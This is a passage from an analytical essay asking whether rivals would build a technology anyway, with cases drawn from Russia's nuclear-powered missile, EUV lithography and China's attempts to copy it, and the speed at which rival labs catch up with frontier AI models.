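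They could not establish whether air passes directly through the reactor core, a lighter but dirtier design, or is heated by a separate sealed loop. They favour the first but do not treat it as settled, and they could not identify the fuel. They also assumed that the videos were faithful and that nuclear energy provides most of the missile's power. Their results therefore show that a missile of this size could fly on a reactor, but not that the one launched in October 2025 did. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *a possible design for burevestnik* (2026) likewise calls their model a plausible design rather than the actual one. If they are right, the October flight was the first by a nuclear-powered aircraft, according to Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026).

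Russia has not put the missile into service. After the flight, Putin said the armed forces still had to decide how to use it, according to the Arms Control Association. The Norwegians expect years of further testing. In August 2026, two Russian aircraft that track missile tests arrived at Novaya Zemlya. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) took their arrival as a possible sign of another launch.

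Putin presents the missile as an answer to American missile defences, and blames the American withdrawal in 2002 from a treaty that limited them. CSIS points out that he said in 2001 that the withdrawal posed no threat to Russia, and that Russia already had an effective way to overcome such defences. Whatever his real motive, the United States did not lead Russia to build Burevestnik by building the same weapon first. Burevestnik might still lead other countries to build similar weapons. Hecla and Kemp warn of a wider race in nuclear propulsion, and note that most of the recent research on uncrewed nuclear aircraft comes from China, although all of it so far consists of calculations.

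### A wait of half a century

The leader went ahead with the bomb and stealth, but it held back on the nuclear-powered missile after ground tests showed that the engine worked. Another state announced such a missile 54 years after the leader held back, and claimed a long flight after 61 years.

Anyone who said in 1964 that somebody would eventually build the missile was probably right. But that prediction gave the American government no reason to finish its own, because a person could believe it and still expect no missile for a decade or two. If an official in 1964 was 90% sure that another state would fly one within sixty years, and assumed the chance was the same every year, the chance of a flight within the first five years was about 17% (1 − 0.1^(5/60) ≈ 0.17).

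The yearly chance surely varied. It seems to have been very low while ballistic missiles looked sufficient, and to have risen when Russian leaders began to worry, or to say they worried, about missile defence. The chance of another Moon landing also changed with politics. In both cases, the date depended more on whether a government wanted the result than on whether engineers could produce it.

American restraint may not have caused the long wait for a nuclear-powered missile. The Soviet Union also had ballistic missiles, so it had the same reason not to pursue a nuclear-powered one, and it might not have done so even if the Americans had gone ahead.

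### Were these projects merely unattractive?

A defender of the inevitability argument can reply that governments dropped these projects because they were of little use, so their history is not evidence about a technology expected to bring great wealth or power.

This is largely right for Pluto. The United States gave up a dangerous way of doing what its other missiles already did. Even now, CSIS judges that Burevestnik doesn't change the balance between the United States and Russia, and Hecla and Kemp think its main value may be prestige and insurance against future missile defences. Pluto therefore doesn't prove that a government will give up a decisive weapon.

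The Moon landing is harder to dismiss, because the US government would not have spent 2.5% of its budget on something it thought useless. But most of the reward went to whoever landed first, so later landings offered much less, and the objection still holds for those who might have followed. Maas identifies three features that seem to have helped actors hold back on their own: a long project with no profitable product on the way to the goal, control of the work by one institution, and public aversion to the technology. Apollo clearly had the first two. Maas thinks all three are weaker or absent in AI.

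However, if we count every abandoned technology as unattractive because someone abandoned it, no case could refute the claim that attractive technologies always get built. To test the claim fairly, we need to estimate a technology's reward without relying on whether people decided to build it.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attempts this with three technologies that people slowed or left alone:

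- Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research.
- Many countries have restricted nuclear power, at an annual cost that sometimes reaches tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

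These cases show that large benefits to society don't guarantee quick development. Strong social norms can hold a technology back, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators have an incentive to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. Delay can also lead to more delay, because builders usually learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them. When countries stopped building reactors, they also stopped learning how to build them cheaply.

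But a technology can benefit society much more than it benefits its builder. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to temptation, and it expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily. Two of its examples also show only partial restraint, since many countries built nuclear power stations and researchers eventually ran a Covid infection trial. No country that held back in any of the three cases faced a rival that could use the technology to defeat it.

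Given this objection, the Moon and missile cases do not show that states will refuse a large reward that they could keep for themselves. But we still cannot conclude that a technology will arrive soon just because it is possible and several states could build it. We would also have to show that at least one rival expects to gain enough, within the next few years, to justify paying for the work. This is difficult to show for a weapon that duplicates an existing one, but it may be easy for a product that customers are already buying.

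## Extreme ultraviolet lithography, made by one company

A nuclear-powered missile offered little to a government that already had ballistic missiles. The machines that print the most advanced computer chips are a fairer test of whether a large reward brings a second builder. The best AI chips depend on these machines, and chipmakers pay around $250 million each for them, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Only the Dutch company ASML has ever sold them. It delivered 44 in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet. At $250 million each, the 2025 deliveries were worth about $11 billion.

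### What the machine does

Chipmakers build a chip in patterned layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto it. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, mostly use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The best of them, immersion machines, have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

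Light of that wavelength is hard to make. An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. The lasers turn the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off the light.

Extreme ultraviolet light is also hard to steer. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum, with mirrors in place of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it, so after eleven reflections about 2% is left (0.7^11 ≈ 0.02), and the light source must be very powerful to make up for the loss. The source must also run for long periods without spattering the mirrors with tin. The German company Carl Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors.

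ASML buys much of each EUV machine from other companies. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, counts more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers in ASML's network. The German company Trumpf supplies the lasers. ASML bought Cymer, which made its light sources, in 2013, and owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. A rival would therefore need other companies that could make equivalent lasers and mirrors, as well as the ability to build the machine.

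### Why Nikon and Canon dropped out

American chipmakers formed a consortium in 1997 to turn government research on EUV into a product, and ASML joined it in 1999. ASML had a working prototype in 2001. The company told Reuters that it took nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019.

The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon were leading makers of lithography machines in the 1990s, and both built experimental EUV equipment. The American government was unwilling to share its early research with them, but they had the optics and engineers to continue on their own. According to AI Futures Project, they failed to solve the harder problem of making a machine that processed wafers reliably enough, and in enough volume, to be profitable for its maker and its customers. ASML spent well over a decade on expensive work to build such a machine, and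 could afford this only because the chipmakers that wanted it, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, invested in the company.

Nikon and Canon could therefore have built a prototype, but it is less clear that they could have paid for the next ten years of development without similar backing. They also had less to gain than the size of the market suggests. Only a few chipmakers would buy EUV machines, initially a few dozen a year, and the largest of them already owned shares in ASML. A second supplier would have had to spend most of what the first did, for a smaller reward.

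### The restrictions on China

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and the first sale was blocked in 2019. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there. The American government imposed much broader controls on chip technology in 2022, and the Dutch government began requiring licences for some immersion DUV machines in 2023. Chinese companies can still buy less advanced machines. Fouquet says the DUV equipment ASML now sells them uses a design from 2015.

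American legislators want to go further. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allied governments 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If they refused, the United States could impose the restrictions itself. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate bill also covers repairs and software updates for machines already in designated Chinese factories. This would hurt more than a ban on new sales, because those machines need regular maintenance.

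JPMorgan analysts estimate that the bill would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, according to Alliancy's *Champions européens* (2026). The Dutch government opposes the bill, and in late November the EU's trade commissioner said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). Congress could still pass it in December as part of the annual defence bill.

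ASML argues that tighter restrictions will make China develop competing machines faster. The company has a financial interest in saying so, since it earned 29.1% of its net sales in China in 2025, though it expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

### Getting more out of older machines

An immersion DUV machine can print the features of a "28-nanometre" chip in a single exposure. (These names no longer describe any measurement, but a smaller number means a newer and denser generation.) To make 7-nanometre chips with the same machine, a chipmaker uses multipatterning, which splits the pattern for one layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another. Multipatterning makes the patterns harder to align and lowers the yield, which is the share of chips that work (TrendForce, 2026).

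As a made-up example, suppose a chip has twenty critical layers and each exposure ruins 1% of the chips. With one exposure per layer, 82% of the chips survive, but with four per layer, only 45% survive and the exposures take four times as long.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses multipatterning to make 7-nanometre chips for the electronics company Huawei. These include Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that the machines used for this came from ASML, and that Chinese companies stockpiled them before the restrictions took effect. According to American Affairs, SMIC is under pressure to push this equipment beyond its intended limits, often with low and inconsistent yields. SMIC has also tried to make 5-nanometre chips this way, apparently without reaching a viable yield.

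China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and IO+ puts its purchases from 2024 to early 2026 at more than $13 billion. But CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, finds that China still cannot make processors or memory chips in the quality and volume it needs, and places Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC.

Fouquet says China is 10 to 15 years behind. His estimate and CEIAS's probably measure different things. CEIAS was comparing chips, and China makes its best chips on Dutch machines. Fouquet, who runs the company China is trying to catch up with, was describing how far China has to go without EUV.

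### The prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

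Former ASML engineers built the prototype, some of them working under false names. They used parts salvaged from older ASML machines or bought second-hand through intermediaries, along with restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About a hundred recent graduates took lithography parts apart and reassembled them. A camera filmed each graduate's desk, and they earned bonuses when they succeeded. Huawei coordinated the wider effort, which involved thousands of engineers. The prototype's main weakness was its optics, because the team could not get mirrors as good as those from Zeiss.

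This account rests mostly on two unnamed people, who had reasons of their own to talk. They said the team could hardly have copied the machine without the ASML veterans. If they are right, a lead based on skill is less secure than the stealth aircraft case suggested, because some of the skill belongs to people who can retire and change employers.

No public evidence from 2026 shows that the prototype has made a working chip. In September, TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) still reported that it had not, but relied on the Reuters report from the previous December. A later success could have stayed secret. Chinese media had claimed that Huawei would start trial production with EUV in 2025, but no primary source ever confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware.

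In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source with an output of more than 15 watts and claimed that 90% of the system was Chinese. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), and the startup's staff expected to need three to five years to prepare for mass production. Even then the startup would have only the light source and not a complete lithography machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

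China has made more progress with the older technology, immersion DUV. In July, The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) carried a Reuters report that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun making the machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. According to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* (2026), some critical parts still come from Japan, and ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026.

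### How long China might need

The published estimates look further apart than they are, because they refer to different milestones.

| Estimate | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project, quoted by Reuters, December 2025 | No estimate | First working chips around 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s | Large-scale 5-nanometre production in the late 2030s |
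| The bank UBS, reported by TrendForce, September 2026 | High-volume production of machines in two to five years | Unlikely within a decade |

Even if China makes its first EUV chips in 2030, it could still need most of another decade to make them in bulk. ASML began shipping demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019.

The AI Futures Project based its forecast on that history. It judged the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML's customers began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method uses the 23 years between the American consortium of 1997 and the first 5-nanometre chips. Adding 23 years to 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, gives 2038, and adding them to 2021, when serious development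 began, gives 2044.

Both methods depend on a single company's experience, and China's position is different. Its engineers know that EUV works and which approach succeeded. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, and China can start with tin. China also has state money, stolen secrets and better software, but its suppliers are weaker and its chipmakers have less experience of helping to perfect a new machine. The forecasters offer their dates as a starting point and leave readers to adjust for these factors.

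Aishengna's machines were in the news within weeks of the forecast, and *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) presented them as undermining it. The machines are some evidence that China is moving faster than ASML did. But the forecast was about large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips, and five machines that still need testing are far from that.

If the late 2030s estimate is right, the follower gap will be close to twenty years, counting from the first commercial chips in 2019. The premise that a rival would build the technology about as soon is already false for EUV, because seven years after those chips no other company has a machine to sell.

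### Does a large reward bring a second builder?

One reading of this history is that even a strong incentive does not guarantee a second builder. EUV machines bring in billions of dollars a year and give some governments power over others, yet the two companies best placed to compete with ASML gave up.

That is true, but it covers a period when most of the world could buy the machine. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States had no need to spend twenty years developing their own, just as Japan and West Germany had less need for nuclear weapons while the United States protected them. The long monopoly is therefore weak evidence of what a state will do once its supply is cut off. China, the one large customer that cannot buy EUV machines, is also the one whose government is known to be copying them.

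This suggests a second interpretation, in which the export controls turned a customer into a determined rival. The dates fit fairly well. Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government initiative, which would have started around 2019, the year of the blocked sale. China also began recruiting chip experts working abroad that year, with signing bonuses of at least 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and then began supporting Chinese toolmakers.

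But China wanted its own lithography industry long before the export controls. The state-backed company SMEE started work on DUV machines in 2002. It built a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011 but has sold almost none, because Chinese chipmakers preferred ASML's machines. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine".

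China's ambition to build its own machines therefore predates the controls. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to put up with inferior domestic machines, and toolmakers can't improve a machine until someone runs wafers through it. SMIC has been testing a domestic immersion machine since September 2025. The controls affected China much as American actions affected the Soviet Union in 1945, when a small existing bomb project became urgent.

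Even if the controls sped up China's work on the machines, they may still have achieved their purpose. Reuters' sources said the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. Suppose China would have built its own EUV machine in 2050 if it could have bought ASML's from 2019, but will now build one in 2038. (The 2050 and 2038 dates are invented.) The controls would have kept EUV out of China's factories for 19 years and shortened the Western monopoly by 12. A government that mainly wants to limit China's chips would accept that trade-off, but it looks worse to anyone who hopes to use the chokepoint later to enforce a common rule on AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can feasibly track new AI chips because there are so few suppliers, and that tracking would become much harder if production spread.

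### Evidence that would decide between the readings

Chinese budgets and internal decisions from before 2019 would best show how much the controls changed. The controls changed little if the state had already committed money on the present scale, and a great deal if spending jumped after the blocked sale. Such a jump would be hard to attribute to the blocked sale alone, because the United States also restricted Huawei in 2019.

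Comparing restricted and unrestricted products is a rougher test. The memory-chip maker YMTC bought roughly half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. Chinese companies can still import photoresist from Japan, and domestic producers have less than 1% of the market for the kinds that DUV machines use. The comparison favours the second reading, unless photoresist is harder to make than chipmaking tools.

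SMIC's choice of machines also matters. If it installs Chinese immersion machines on production lines where it could legally use ASML's, the Chinese industry no longer needs the controls to drive its development. The controls are still driving it if SMIC uses Chinese machines only where it can't get anything else. The MATCH Act would provide another test if it passes, because Aishengna's plan for about twenty machines in 2027 was already public.

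Companies outside China are the better test of the first reading. The American startup Substrate is trying to build a rival system that uses X-rays. If it wins customers who could have bought from ASML, then the reward was enough to attract a second builder after all, though slowly. And if China still has no commercial EUV machine in the 2040s, after decades of state funding and with ASML's example to copy, then even a determined rival that can't buy the machines elsewhere can fail to build one.

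## Who can build frontier AI and how soon rivals catch up

Only one company sells the machines that print the best AI chips, but several companies buy the chips and train frontier AI on them. If one of these developers stopped, the others might match its work within weeks or might need more than a year, depending on how many remain and how far behind they are.

### Nine firms in two countries

Computing power, staff and recent results are all possible tests of whether a firm can build frontier AI. Results are the best single test, because a firm can own many chips and still train a mediocre model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. At least seven firms had matched GPT-5 by June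 2026.

| Firm | Country | First model to match GPT-5 | Months after GPT-5 | Firm's best score by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5, August 2025 | – | 161.3 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6 | 161.0 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 | 152.7 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 8 | 154.6 |
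| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 | 151.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 9 | 153.2 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek and Musk's xAI each came within about a point of GPT-5. That gap is smaller than the index's margin of error, so nine firms is a fairer count than seven. OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot have released newer models since June, so the order has probably changed, but the list is more likely to have grown than shrunk.

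Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had models that led the index between June 2024 and June 2026. Epoch AI also finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, averaging seven.

The number of rivals therefore depends on who is deciding whether to stop. By this count, an American lab has eight rivals. The American government would have one, China, if it could stop all its own firms.

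It is less clear how hard China is trying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But Chinese companies plainly want to sell good models, and that commercial motive may be enough to make premise 1 (that someone else will build the technology) true.

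### Chips, staff and exports to China

The field looks more uneven when measured by computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. AI labs use most of their computing for experiments, so a firm with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Barnett reports that a fairly small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that most AI chips are in the United States.

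Barnett thinks only a small group of researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and the richest labs can outbid the others for them. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

China is short of chips partly because of the American export controls of 2022. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia, the leading supplier, could sell the H200, now two generations behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. A rule issued in January capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers and required independent testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

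HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, an aggregated news report and so a weak source, says that American officials had approved about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, roughly a quarter of the number requested. But Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that deliveries were still negligible in July.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and excluded Chinese data centre revenue from its forecast, as Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Nvidia did not explain why.

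Chinese firms can also rent American chips in other countries. The American government moved to limit this on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The Chinese government has also limited imports because it wants its technology companies to use domestic processors. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. A government that expected the next year or two of AI development to be decisive would be very unlikely to keep them out. Beijing may be thinking about the longer term, when a domestic chip industry would matter more than one shipment.

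### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. No later model has led for a hundred days. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the top place and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure understates how long a firm can stay in front, because Epoch AI counts models, and a firm's new model often replaces its own earlier one in the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other for a total of 194 days. Four more OpenAI models led in succession from April to November 2025, about seven months. Some of these leads were small, though, and Epoch counts any higher score as a new leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

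The inevitability argument depends more on how quickly rivals catch up than on who leads. It took nearly a year for any rival to match GPT-4, but only a little over three months for one to match GPT-5. A Chinese firm reached GPT-5's level after eight months. These gaps are much shorter than those for the atomic bomb or stealth aircraft.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of the leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After publication the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. A new frontier capability therefore becomes available to everyone in roughly the time that open-weight models take to catch up.

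In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

The four-month figure comes from a test that is generous to open-weight models. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not yet clearly better. They re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open-weight model as matching the leading one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required its score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

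The gap in points fits the longer figure better. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so four months of progress is about 5 points. But the gap between open-weight and closed models averaged 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their best models.

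All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Premise 2, that a rival would build the technology about as soon, is about the second length of time. Nobody can measure it until the follower gets there, and it will be longer than the first if the leader has just made an unusually large jump.

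*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the same difference on another index. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching a closed OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Cyberattacks are a clearer case, because the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many models on the same simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one network that requires a 32-step attack, roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so within about a month.

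Mythos Preview can't have led OpenAI to start work on GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI must have begun training it earlier. Two well-funded labs were working on the same problem at the same time, and either would have produced a model that could finish the attack by about May, so premise 2 was true for Anthropic alone.

The next group was much further behind. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on the simulated network as a closed model from November 2025. It kept pace with a stronger model up to the eleventh step, then stalled. On shorter cyber tasks it matched models from February. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025, but warned that this gap did not predict when an open-weight model would repeat the jump made in April. CAISI,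 the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the best closed American models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), but those benchmarks did not measure the capabilities Amodei meant. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the best open-weight model in cyber, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, at the low end of his range.

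A lead of a few months can still be useful. Anthropic let partner organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software before releasing the model publicly. In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing strongly suggests that the model found them, but does not prove it.

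Defenders may not have long to install the fixes. Later in October, Epoch's researchers reported using GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### How much the followers owe to the leaders

AI developers can learn from a rival's success, published methods, former employees and models. If followers depend on the leaders for this knowledge, they would slow down when the leaders stopped.

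China's recent AI boom began partly as a response to an American product. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Chinese commentators to ask why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China, and how Chinese labs scrambled to build their own models. The government had published a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier, so ChatGPT made an existing effort more urgent, much as Hiroshima did for the Soviet bomb project. But the United States had also imposed chip controls in October 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the urgency came from ChatGPT.

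In AI, showing that something is possible has helped rivals catch up quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several other labs released their own within months, some using several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

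Published methods and researchers changing jobs help followers catch up less than one might expect, because they also help the leaders. Large labs read the smaller labs' papers and hire their researchers. A follower that learns a method on the day of release also needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy the leaders' methods.

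Training on a leader's outputs helps followers more. A developer can ask a rival's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distilling a strong DeepSeek model took about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. American companies want the US government to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

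Epoch roughly estimates that distillation can cut the computing power needed to approach the leaders severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek's full R1 model scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while a smaller model trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1% and the smallest scored 33.8%. Distillation also can't replace the long process of learning to reason by trial and error.

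If the leaders stopped, a follower would probably slow down, but it would keep going. DeepSeek, for example, would still have the efficient training methods it invented, which other labs now study. Nobody has measured how much the followers' pace depends on the leaders.

A leader can also limit what it gives away, since rivals can't train on the outputs of a model it keeps private.

### If one lab stops, and if all the leaders stop

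By a rough calculation from Epoch's scores, the world would have had almost the same capability about seven weeks later if OpenAI had never built GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI released that model, which scores 161.3, on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scores 161.0, on 9 June.

Suppose instead that OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped. Google's best model scored 155.1 in February. At 14 points a year, Google would have needed a little over five months to gain the missing 6.2 points. It would have reached that level in late July, a delay of about three months.

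If every American firm had stopped, Alibaba would have been the closest remaining firm. It was 8.1 points short in May and, at 14 points a year, would have needed about seven more months, for a delay of nearly eight months. But 14 points a year is the leaders' pace, and Alibaba would have had no American models to learn from, so the last column assumes that the remaining firms progress half as fast.

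| Who stops | Who reaches the level next | Delay at 14 points a year | Delay at 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 7 weeks (actual gap) | – |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Google | 3 months | 8.5 months |
| All American firms | Alibaba | 8 months | 15 months |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Firms improve in jumps, so Moonshot's July model might have reached a similar level sooner than the table suggests. The remaining firms might also speed up as customers and staff moved to them. The comparison between the rows is still fairly robust. One lab acting alone delays progress by weeks, so the inevitability argument is nearly right in that case. The leading group acting together delays it by at least the gap to the next tier, and by more if that tier has been relying on the leaders.

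### Will more firms be able to build it?

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they needed to. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let rival states check one another. It works only if training a dangerous model requires a large, visible collection of chips. Several trends could remove that requirement, and more actors could then build such models.

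Falling training costs are one reason rivals can catch up. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide to be much help in predicting when rivals will catch up. If a model costs $1 billion to train today (an invented figure), the same capability would cost about $110 million in two years at the slow rate and under $300,000 at the fast one.

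Epoch's estimates for two real models fall within that range. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came within half a point of GPT-5's score about eight months after GPT-5, using roughly a seventh of the computing power. But Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and DeepSeek could learn from models that OpenAI and others had already built.

Chips are spreading too, through smuggling and ordinary sales. Most are still in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Researchers are also learning to train one model across several sites. If that works well enough, a developer could combine many small groups of chips, each below the size that inspectors look for.

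Released weights are the fastest way for rivals to catch up, because the recipient doesn't have to train anything. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that trains a dangerous model and then regrets it cannot prove to a rival state that it deleted every copy. Barnett adds that a model able to do AI research could help others build more models, which would make limits on human researchers much less effective.

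He thinks some of these changes would be harder to undo than others. States that refuse inspections can later accept them, and governments could in principle collect scattered chips, though with difficulty. But they could almost never withdraw a training method or a published model.

The cost of staying at the frontier makes it harder for rivals to catch up. Capital spending by the largest cloud computing companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI expects the leading labs soon to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be "actually widening". The leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed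 up their research.

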